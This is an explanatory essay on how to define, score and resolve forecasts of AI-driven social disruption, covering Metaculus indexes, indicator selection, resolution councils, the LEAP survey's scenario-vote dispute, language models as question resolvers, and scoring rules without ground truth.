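Metaculus treats its index weights as open to challenge. When it announced the format, it wrote that "it would be a sorry index that received no push-back" and asked readers which questions were missing. It lets authors base weights on a quantitative measure, such as value of information (how much the answer to one question is expected to change belief about another), or choose weights that are completely "vibes-based".

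If the questions, probabilities and weights are published, a critic who dislikes any of them can substitute their own and recompute the score. Two people who disagree about whether AI will be "disruptive" can also compare their scores to see whether they differ over probabilities or weights. If they gave different probabilities, one of them will turn out to have been closer. If only their weights differ, they agree about what is likely to happen but disagree about how much it matters, so waiting until 2030 won't settle the dispute.

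An index's weights have to be fixed at some point, because an author who can still change them after half the questions have resolved can choose the result. Metaculus already discourages changes to a single question's criteria once forecasting has begun, and the same reasoning applies to weights. An author who accepts a later criticism could leave the old index unchanged and publish a corrected one beside it.

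Being open about the weights doesn't prevent double counting or cancellation, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights. The simplest protection is to show the component forecasts along with the score, so readers can see what produced it.

By July 2026, Metaculus had three live indexes: one on AGI readiness (8 questions), one on how fast society is integrating AI (21), and one on the threat to American democracy (40). None of them measures disruption from AI directly. A country could adopt AI quickly without much upheaval, or be well prepared and still go through one.

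### Choosing questions that separate two futures

Workshop participants chose questions that seemed important and uncertain. Another way to choose is to describe two sharply different futures and look for observations that would show which one is coming. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Steve Newman does this for the arrival of AGI, which he defines as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that appear. He describes a fast path to AGI and the slowest path he can make a good argument for, then uses the two to develop a list of leading indicators.

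This is a demanding standard. Suppose a reader thinks the fast and slow futures are equally likely. An event that has an 80% chance of happening by 2028 in the fast future and a 20% chance in the slow one is a very good indicator. The reader should raise their probability of the fast future to 80% if it happens and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. But if an event has an 80% chance in the fast future and a 70% chance in the slow one, seeing it should raise that probability only from 50% to 53%, even if the event fills the newspapers.

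Overlap is a problem here too. If three events are each as informative as the first one and are independent within each future, observing all three would raise the reader's probability from 50% to more than 98%. If they are three reports of the same development, it should rise only to 80%.

Somebody has to supply the 80% and the 20% in these calculations, ideally people who expect different futures and will commit themselves in advance. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who expects fast change, tries to get such a commitment from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who does not. She proposes building an agent that can do some task, though too slowly and expensively to sell, as a preview of what will be affordable later, and asks whether such a demonstration would change his view. Narayanan is more interested in evidence between "pure benchmarks" and "pure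 vibes", such as trials in which some people get an AI tool and others don't. He also wants to measure reliability separately from capability.

Cotra's expectations are as sweeping as Gates's. She thinks there is a good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers. But she has also proposed things to watch along the way, which Mogensen and Stockton summarize in *Beyond benchmarks*. One is the share of code changes inside AI companies that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. Another is how much authority over higher-level decisions the companies give to AI in practice. She regards observed productivity as the ultimate measure. She trusts benchmarks less because they are tidier than real work, new models max them out, and companies decide when to announce the scores.

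A handful of companies hold most of these figures and may not want to publish them, which is a serious problem for resolving questions. Cotra considers having a third party publish an industry-wide average, but doubts that this would keep the companies anonymous, since there are so few of them. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies and is too thin for forecasting. A question about AI-reviewed code could therefore be an excellent indicator but be annulled because the data was never published.

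Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, choose their indicators from a map of causes. Experts first list milestones on the way to some large event. The paper recommends asking people about what they know firsthand, so a machine learning researcher would describe the limitations of the methods they use every day, and the organizers would turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A allows progress on B. The milestones that underpin many others are the indicators, called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

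Suppose the large event is the loss of most entry-level office work. Experts might draw arrows from "AI can work unsupervised for a full day" to "companies let AI handle customer complaints", "law firms stop hiring trainees" and "banks close their back offices". An index author might give points for all three outcomes and so count the same cause three times. Someone using the experts' map would watch the first milestone, which leads to all three, and would probably get an earlier warning.

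Earlier warnings are less closely linked to the outcome. AI could work unsupervised for a full day while law firms went on hiring trainees because clients or regulators demanded it. Another limitation is that the arrows represent opinions. Cremer and Whittlestone present the method as a prototype and caution that putting numbers on the arrows may convey false certainty when the question is very broad. They illustrate the method with two events, the arrival of high-level machine intelligence and harm to political systems from language models. The second is closer to what people mean by upheaval.

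Other projects use indicators that are more strongly linked to disruption but give later warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 direct measures of economic impact, and its July 2026 update found no decisive evidence of transformation. Jackson describes a set that also covers social and cultural change in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, and warns that the change may come as small shifts that are hard to attribute to AI.

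### From a score to a verdict

Even a well-built index only produces a number, and someone still has to decide whether that number amounts to disruption. A forecaster could decide this in advance by naming a threshold. Suppose Gates accepted the three invented questions, with their weights of 5, 3 and −2, and agreed that a final score of 40 or more would count as serious instability. His forecast could then be shown to be false by a test he had accepted.

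The index can't reach the threshold of 40 unless customer service jobs fall by a third, because that question holds half the points. If they didn't fall that far, mass graduate unemployment and stagnant wages together would leave the index at zero. If the three questions are independent, the probability of reaching 40 is 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 31%, which the index's current value of −10 doesn't show.

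The democracy index comes with a way to look for mistakes of this kind. Bright Line Watch lists one question that doesn't count toward the index, on how its own experts will rate American democracy. If the index improves while the experts' rating falls, either the questions left out something the experts noticed or the experts misjudged the country. The check isn't fully independent, because the same group helped to build the index. An index of AI disruption could include a similar question, asking a panel in 2035 how disruptive the past decade had been, but the panel would have to decide for itself what "disruptive" meant.

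## The case for keeping the vague words and appointing judges

Historians agree that the Great Depression was an upheaval without needing a numerical threshold, though they still argue about what caused it. People who favor judges take this as evidence that we recognize upheaval when we see it, and that question writers lose the word's meaning when they reduce it to figures in advance. They would keep the natural wording and appoint judges beforehand to decide whether the forecast came true.

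Courts already work this way. A law can forbid negligent driving without listing every negligent act, because a judge or jury will apply the word to the facts. A jury judging Gates's forecast of twenty years of instability could consider unemployment, riots and fallen governments together. It could ignore a fall in call center jobs caused by reclassification. It could also consider kinds of trouble nobody had imagined in 2026. An index can't do that, because somebody has to write its questions in advance.

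### Rules first or judgment later

Some writers on forecasting compare this choice to the one between rules and principles in accounting. American standards rely heavily on detailed rules, while international standards rely more on general principles, such as consistency and full disclosure. A company that closed its books on December 18 to leave out a large loss on December 23 would violate those principles even if no rule fixed the date. Rules make accounts easier to compare and to check by computer, but clever people find gaps in them, so someone has to keep adding more. Principles cover tricks that nobody foresaw, but they leave honest companies unsure where the boundary lies.

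Rules make decisions more predictable, and they are attractive when people don't trust whoever will decide. For example, a camera can enforce a speed limit, but a ban on unsafe driving depends on a police officer's opinion. Forecasters competing for prizes tend to want rules for the same reasons. But the people who read forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind, which sometimes requires judgment.

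A moderate policy is to use the question writer's intent to settle ambiguous wording but to follow clear wording as written. If a question relies on a published data series and the agency replaces it with a better one, the writer obviously intended to use the replacement. Writers can also word questions to leave room for intent. A question on whether Congress will pass a particular numbered bill on AI layoffs would resolve as no even if Congress passed the same provisions as part of a larger bill. Asking about "a law such as this one" avoids that result, but somebody then has to decide whether the law that passed is similar enough.

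The moderate policy doesn't help when clear wording gives a silly result. For example, offshoring alone could settle a question about customer service jobs that was meant to be about AI. To avoid that, the judge must be free to answer the vague question itself ("Did AI wipe out customer service work?") and treat the number of jobs only as evidence.

### Resolution councils

A resolution council is a named group that makes such judgments. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website in which many questions resolve to the council's best estimate. One is about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't publish the figure, and its mixture of state and private business makes it unclear what counts as government spending, so the council would have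 to decide.

The question writer can give a council a definition and some worked cases to start from. To measure how much labor AI has automated, the list proposes taking all the hours people worked in 2023 and estimating how many fewer hours it would take in the later year to produce the same output or a close substitute. It suggests that perhaps 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated, since managers now write their own emails instead of dictating to a secretary. It also counts ordering screens at McDonald's as a close substitute for a waiter, even though a waiter might be more attentive. Like legal precedents, these cases show the council how generously to read "close substitute".

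The list also includes the question of how much risk of human extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. A council could answer this but perhaps shouldn't. The council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters do, so its answer would be little more than another forecast. A council is useful when it will have evidence that the forecasters lacked. Gates's prediction easily meets this condition, since a council that meets in 2046 will have lived through the two decades the prediction covers.

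Gates and a sceptic could agree to have five historians vote in October 2046 on whether the previous twenty years brought profound social and financial instability. They would not have to agree on an unemployment rate. Each side could choose two historians, and those four could choose the fifth. The two sides would still have to decide which countries the historians should consider, whether "partly" is an allowed answer, and who replaces a historian who dies before the vote. The historians would also need to vote separately on whether AI was the cause.

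Some question writers define an outcome by what a hypothetical panel of judges would decide. METR (2025), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports a survey about AI speeding up AI research. No single benchmark allowed a faithful comparison between models, so the survey relied on a "theoretical" panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. Forecasters then know what sort of judgment to predict, but the panel can't resolve the question because it doesn't exist.

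### How LEAP uses its experts

LEAP has judges available. For its first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. It also surveys the public and a group of superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament that Tetlock's team won. Each monthly survey has five or six questions and should take an expert 30 to 40 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for completing a full year, and superforecasters receive $1,000. Murphy and colleagues weight the four expert fields equally in their results and ask panelists to explain their forecasts in writing.

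The institute prefers to resolve questions from published data, but it sometimes leaves a vague term to a vote. One LEAP question is about the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs. If the institute's staff can't confidently decide whether a drug qualifies, at least five outside specialists will vote on whether its discovery involved "significant use of AI techniques".

For other questions, the panel itself is the judge, so a poll can resolve them. In the first survey, panelists described in their own words the main cognitive limitations of AI systems. The institute grouped their replies into a list, which included making things up and lacking long-term memory. In the next survey, the institute asked what percentage of the expert panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each item on the list was still a serious limitation.

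### Placing AI on the Technological Richter Scale

LEAP's broadest question about AI and society uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Like the scale for earthquakes, it is roughly logarithmic. To forecast AI's net impact on human society by the end of 2040, panelists divide 100% among six levels.

| Level | Name | Effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
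| 5 | Technology of the month | Succeeds commercially and matters in its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Disrupts its field and has some effects beyond it | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Measurably affects daily life | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Broadly disrupts society | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Changes the course of human history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
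| 10 | Epoch-defining event | Changes the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked this question in the summer of 2025 and repeated it in LEAP's eighth survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The question defines level 8 as broad disruption of society, and few forecasts of disruption come as close to the ordinary meaning of the word. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which is in effect a 70% chance that AI will be at least that disruptive by 2040.

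The scale measures net impact, so a forecast on it isn't quite a forecast of upheaval. An AI that cured most diseases without eliminating any jobs could rank as high as one that eliminated office jobs. Electricity, a benchmark for level 8, changed nearly everything about daily life, but few people would call its arrival a time of turmoil.

Expectations rose over nine months among people who answered both surveys. The experts' average level went from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

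An average level is an odd measure on a logarithmic scale. If each level had ten times the impact of the one below, level 10 would have 100 times the impact of level 8. If the impact of level 8 counts as one unit, the 11% chance of level 10 would add 11 units to the expected impact, compared with 2.4 from level 9 and 0.35 from level 8. Most of the expected impact would therefore come from the level these experts consider the least likely of the three.

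Under its rules, the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective", so these forecasts will never be scored. The institute instead offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations. A supporter of judges would object that subjective questions are the ones that need judges. In 2040 the institute could ask a new panel to place AI on the same scale, then score the forecasts against the panel's vote.

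But that panel would find it hard to compare a few decades of AI with some ten thousand years of farming, and much of AI's effect might still be to come. Judges who ranked electricity in its early years, before factories had gained much from it, would probably have placed it too low.

### The vote on slow, moderate or rapid progress

The institute does plan a panel vote on a different LEAP question. In December 2030 it will ask which of three descriptions best matches AI's progress. The descriptions concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so they don't measure disruption. But the question is a good test of the method because the descriptions are long, vivid and impossible to reduce to one figure.

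- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can resolve most customer complaints. In some modern homes, robots can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and a company could replace nearly all of its customer service staff. Driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can.
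- **Rapid:** No human freelancer can outperform AI at writing software. AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and it can do years of research in months or less.

Panelists had to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each description. The average expert answered 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as probabilities in their November 2025 paper, writing that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of a world that most closely matched the rapid scenario.

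Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected within days in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Her first complaint was that respondents who expected almost no progress had no option slower than the "slow" scenario, which seemed to her to describe something close to AGI. She pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. Setting the minimum so high might also lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

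She also noticed that the report sometimes dropped the words "best matching". A forecaster who expects AI to stall should predict votes for "slow" because it is the nearest of the three options, even if they don't believe household robots will load dishwashers by 2030.

On November 20 she added a third objection, that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal then took up this point and, by Bouchard's account, helped persuade the institute.

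But a panelist could read the question in three ways. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress but doesn't fully trust the future judges. The panelist expects the judges to settle on "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that they settle on "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

The institute had asked for a share of votes, which needs another calculation. With a panel of 57, the panelist might expect 49 votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 votes. The median is 13 votes, because that outcome has a 77% chance. LEAP scores single-number answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average.

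| What the panelist takes the question to mean | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to settle on "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (scored by squared error) | 37% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (scored by the plain size of the miss) | 23% |

The same arithmetic run backwards shows that the published 23% is consistent with very different beliefs about rapid progress. If panelists took the question literally and expected judges like these, an answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress almost no chance. If they expected nobody to vote for "rapid" wrongly, it would mean a chance of about 27%. If they misread the question as the simple one in the first row, 23% was their probability of rapid progress.

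David Mathers, a forecaster who took the survey, wrote in the comments under Bouchard's post that he had mistaken the survey question for one about which scenario would get the most votes. He thought his mistake was decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, replied to Bouchard in the same discussion, noting that such comments aren't the institute's official position. Murphy agreed to restore the words "best matching" but defended most of the design, arguing that three scenarios can't cover every future, that more would have tired the respondents, and that other LEAP questions allow for very little progress. Murphy added that asking about a vote lets the institute reward accuracy, which it couldn't do if it just asked people what they believed.

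Another advantage of asking about other people's votes is that a stubborn panelist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still honestly forecast what colleagues will say. But the forecast depends on both the panelist's view of AI and their view of the colleagues. Someone who is sure progress will be slow but thinks half the panel will mistakenly call it rapid gives the same answer as someone who thinks rapid progress is an even bet and trusts the panel completely.

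Bouchard used a volcano to explain why the reported probabilities made no sense to her. By 2050, either practically all volcanologists or practically none will say that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. She argued that someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should therefore predict that 100% of them will say so, which isn't the probability that person gives to an eruption.

She is right if the scoring rewards the median. Under squared error, the best answer is the mean, 51%, for the same reason that the Brier score rewards an honest probability. If the judges are sure to be unanimous and correct, the expected share of votes equals the probability of the event, so the institute's original reading would have been correct for a question about volcanoes. But reasonable judges may disagree about whether "rapid progress" happened, which is why that question needed judges and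 why the institute's reading is wrong for it.

The institute accepted the criticism about shares and probabilities. By December 2, 2025, it had changed the paper to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress best matches the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to the survey's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues had meanwhile worded the question differently in a related survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the judges. Economists gave an average of 38.6% to slow, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid progress. This wording does produce probabilities, but the paper's summary describes them as the chance that a scenario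 will most closely match the real world. That is again a different question, unless the panel is sure to be right.

A better design would ask panelists first how likely they think rapid progress is, and then how likely the panel is to choose "rapid". Nobody could score the first answer, but the institute could score the second in 2030. A large gap between the two would show that a panelist distrusts the judges.

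### Judges who read the same words differently

The wording of the question can be fixed, but the dispute also exposed a problem with the judges. Murphy mentioned that some respondents thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025, while Bouchard, who had read the same few paragraphs, put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%.

Bouchard suggests several reasons for such gaps. Readers disagree about whether an AI system must do a task as reliably as a person or only manage it sometimes, and whether a novel can be any text of the right length or has to be a book that people want to read. They also disagree about whether the examples in a scenario are the full list of what AI can do or samples from thousands of tasks. The question stated standards for cost and reliability, but evidently they weren't enough.

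This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to appoint judges to decide what counts as "disruption". Some of these people disagreed about what existed at the time, even though they could have tried the systems themselves. A council on AI and society would face the same kind of disagreement over a less clearly defined subject. Its members might disagree, for example, about whether a generation of graduates working in jobs below their training is an upheaval or a bad decade for graduates.

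A nearly unanimous vote can also conceal disagreement about, for example, whether a robot can load a dishwasher. If AI hardly improves before 2030, a judge who thinks it met the slow description in 2025 will choose "slow", and so will a judge who thinks it still falls far short of that description.

Appointing more judges reduces only the errors that come from carelessness or bad information. If five judges each have an independent 80% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority will be right about 94% of the time, but this assumes that a right verdict exists. When judges differ because they understand the word differently, a larger panel gives a more precise measure of how popular each meaning is.

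The choice of judges then matters a great deal. The rules for LEAP's scenario question describe a panel in which 10% of the experts are economists, and commit the institute to recruiting a new panel of that composition if the membership changes significantly. In the first three surveys, economists made up 24% of the expert respondents. The discrepancy may not matter much for AI capabilities, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the fields. But samples from the same field can also differ. In early 2026 the median economist on the LEAP panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% among the economists Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed. The timing of the surveys may explain some of the gap.

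Judges can make their verdicts more predictable by practicing. Before forecasting opens, a council could vote on cases that everyone already knows, such as whether the internet brought profound instability between 1995 and 2015, or whether the pandemic did in 2020. If its members split evenly, forecasters would know the resolution depends largely on who attends the final meeting. If they agreed, forecasters would learn more about the meaning of "profound instability" from their votes and written reasons than from a definition. LEAP's scenario question had no such practice round. Murphy says the institute tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but each addition lengthens the survey.

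A newer question from the institute, about AGI, combines a definition with a vote. Under the definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists give the probability that more than 50% of the LEAP panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The judges have a much narrower question to decide than "Has AGI arrived?", and asking for a probability avoids the confusion over shares of votes.

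The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of ever happening. If it does happen, the median expert puts the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that the vote ever succeeds gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so a majority vote would become more likely than not between those two years.

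The panel may not last until 2060. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year survey, so a vote that year would need successors who had nothing to do with the original question and who may apply different standards. People who grew up with very capable AI might not think it remarkable, and might not call a system AGI even if it would have astonished the panel of 2026. The numbers in the definition offer some protection against this, but "profound instability" has no numbers attached, and a council that meets after twenty turbulent years may regard turbulence as normal.

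The Forecasting Research Institute reused the three scenarios in a later survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked how likely various harms would be under particular scenarios, to estimate how much risk rapid AI progress adds. If respondents still read the scenarios differently, two people could give different risks for "rapid progress" because they are imagining different AI systems.

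### Language models as judges

Human councils are slow and expensive, and their members may die before a question resolves. Language models might be able to do the judging instead. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale for the company FutureSearch in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, though with precise questions instead of vague ones.

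Their system starts from news articles and company forecasts. AI agents that can search the web propose rough questions about each, and other agents add exact criteria. A third set checks every question for quality and ambiguity, and checks whether an AI agent will be able to resolve it. In autumn 2025 the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of the year.

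In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. They didn't all agree on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled those. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled 5.

An experienced human forecaster then carefully resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and found four errors. The system had answered two questions incorrectly and had answered two others that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. (This is above 4% because their method adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success, giving 5 in 102.) The human took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

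The machines' clearest weakness was failing to annul questions that had no valid answer. The human found three questions in the sample that needed annulment, and the system had caught one of them. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, nine times as many as the system annulled. The Gemini agents would have annulled none. They tended to accept a snippet from a search page without checking whether the question's criteria allowed that source. In one case, a government shutdown had stopped collection of the data the question depended on.

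A judge of social disruption would need to recognize when the evidence is too weak to support a yes or no. Statistical agencies change their methods, surveys end, and evidence that AI caused a change is often missing. A model that gives a confident answer anyway would hide these problems. Newer models may do this less often, but someone would have to test them on questions that have no good answer.

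The 95% accuracy also applies to questions from which the system had already removed most of the vagueness. To pass the checks, a question needed the top rating for clarity and a "very certainly yes" on whether an agent could resolve it. About nine in ten drafts were left out of the final set. "Did AI bring profound instability?" would surely have been rejected, so the study doesn't show how well a model would judge it.

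It does hint at how stable such a verdict would be. Two of the three Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions. The third had differently worded instructions and disagreed with each of the others on 100 or more. Changing the instructions therefore produced extra disagreement even on questions designed to have one clear answer. On a vague question, whoever writes the judge's instructions could greatly influence the verdict.

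One advantage of using a model instead of a council of historians is that the two sides can test it before anyone makes a forecast. They can save a particular model and its instructions, give it hundreds of invented histories of 2026 to 2046, and see which ones it classifies as unstable. A forecaster who dislikes the results can refuse to take part. Both sides would need to trust that the model will still run in twenty years and that its maker, probably an AI company, hasn't trained it to produce judgments favorable to AI.

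## The case for forecasting without a resolution

A forecast of Gates's twenty years of instability can't be scored until 2046, whether it is resolved by a published figure, an index or a council. Few people will work hard for such a distant reward, and until then nobody can use the scores to decide whose advice to take. So some researchers want to score forecasters now, by comparing their forecasts with other people's. Others doubt that probabilities of upheaval are worth having, and would rather prepare for several futures or measure how well a society could cope.

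### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that don't communicate, and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. That median is available as soon as everyone has answered, unlike a panel's vote in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might reward accuracy because, if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

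The forecasters could also agree on a different answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. An answer of 0 takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modeling. If each expects the others to say 0, nobody gains by working harder. But if Anna always does the modeling, and the others know that somebody in the group does, they can win only by doing it too.

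This solution assumes that careful forecasters will reach the same answer. That is doubtful for AI and society, given that Bouchard and some LEAP panelists disagreed about what AI could already do in 2025.

A second model in the paper covers forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize. If *t* is a forecaster's own best estimate, *m* is what they expect the others to say, and *α* and *π* are the weights they put on truth and prize, their best answer is

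(*αt* + *πm*) ÷ (*α* + *π*)

A forecaster who thinks the others are unbiased has no reason to expect *m* to differ from *t*, so the best answer is an honest one. But suppose a forecaster believes upheaval has a 40% chance, expects the others to say 10%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. The best answer is then (40 + 3 × 10) ÷ 4, or 17.5%.

Private knowledge can disappear in the same way. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

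In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how close they came to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group knew that its prizes would go to people drawn at random.

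| Group | People | Median error, middle forecast only | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower numbers are better, and zero is the control group's average. The group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raised the average. On the middle forecast, rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. When all five percentiles counted, it worked slightly less well than rewarding accuracy, but still clearly better than no incentive.

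Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that these participants were predicting superforecasters rather than their peers. They probably assumed that the superforecasters knew better, which gave them a good reason to look for the truth. The superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes accurately, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when neither group's forecasts will ever be checked against an outcome.

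The second study came closer to that situation. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. Comparing ordinary conditional forecasts could have misled them. Governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are rising, so a mask mandate could coincide with more deaths even if masks work. (Similarly, unemployment might be higher in years when Congress funds retraining.) The researchers told forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed.

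The teams agreed closely about which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings. No one can check those rankings directly, but the teams also forecast deaths without any new policy, and most of them greatly underestimated the epidemic. Their pooled median for 2020, recorded in early August, was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, near the 75th percentile of their forecasts. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had reported nearly 317,000 by late September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

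### When the crowd is the answer key

Proxy scoring doesn't need two teams. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) keeps the squared error of the Brier score but replaces the outcome with a combined forecast from the crowd. It first moves the crowd's average, *a*, away from 50% with the formula *a*² ÷ (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²), which turns 70% into 84%. It does this because people who lean the same way on different evidence would usually be more confident if they pooled it.

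They tried this on 98 questions from Tetlock's tournament team. The task was to use two forecasters' answers to 30 questions to tell which of them was better. Scores based on real outcomes identified the better forecaster an estimated 82% of the time, and proxy scores did so 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, probably because a single lucky outcome distorts them less. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) rank measures of this kind second among the signs of forecasting skill, behind accuracy against real outcomes.

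Witkowski and colleagues prove that their rule rewards honesty only if the crowd's forecast is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average. Suppose the true probability of upheaval is 60%. Nine forecasters say 10% because they all trust the same reassuring study, and one says 60%. Their average is 15%, which the formula turns into 3%.

| Forecaster says | Penalty against the crowd | Expected penalty against the real outcome |
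|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.325 | 0.24 |

The best forecaster gets by far the worst proxy score. Making the average more extreme also makes this worse, because it treats nine readers of one study as nine independent sources.

A similar error could have occurred in LEAP under reciprocal scoring. Panelists who forecast the share of working hours that AI would assist saw an outdated baseline of 2%. A panelist who knew the newer figure but expected everyone else to use the outdated one would have had a reason to use it too.

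*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring traders against a final forecast that is intended to be better informed than their own. Traders forecast one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. It then pays most traders according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, treating the final forecast as the truth. The last few traders receive a flat fee because they could have influenced the final forecast too easily. With a 1-in-60 chance of closing after each forecast, a market would average 60 traders, of whom the last 10 might receive the flat fee.

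If the last forecast is *r* and a trader moves the market from *p* to *q*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

A trader who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. All the traders could still give the same number whatever they believed, as Anna, Bob and Charlie were tempted to do, but they would earn less than if they were honest. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium (no trader gains by lying if the others are honest). The proof assumes that traders start with the same beliefs and have independent evidence.

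Traders are unlikely to have independent information on a subject as widely discussed as AI. Suppose a market on upheaval stands at 20%, and three traders have read the same alarming essay, which should double the odds. Each thinks the others have found something new, so the forecast rises to 33%, then 50%, then 67%, when it should have stopped at 33%. Because the market pays according to its final forecast, the second trader still earns 0.17 for moving it to 50%. If the market had paid out on a real event with a 33% chance, the same move would have lost about 0.06 on average.

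Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. In one experiment, players of a simple game soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people who received a fixed payment were more honest. Many apparently successful tests of one well-known method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, only told participants that honesty would maximize their reward. That statement reliably improved answers, but it isn't always true, and it might stop working once people find out.

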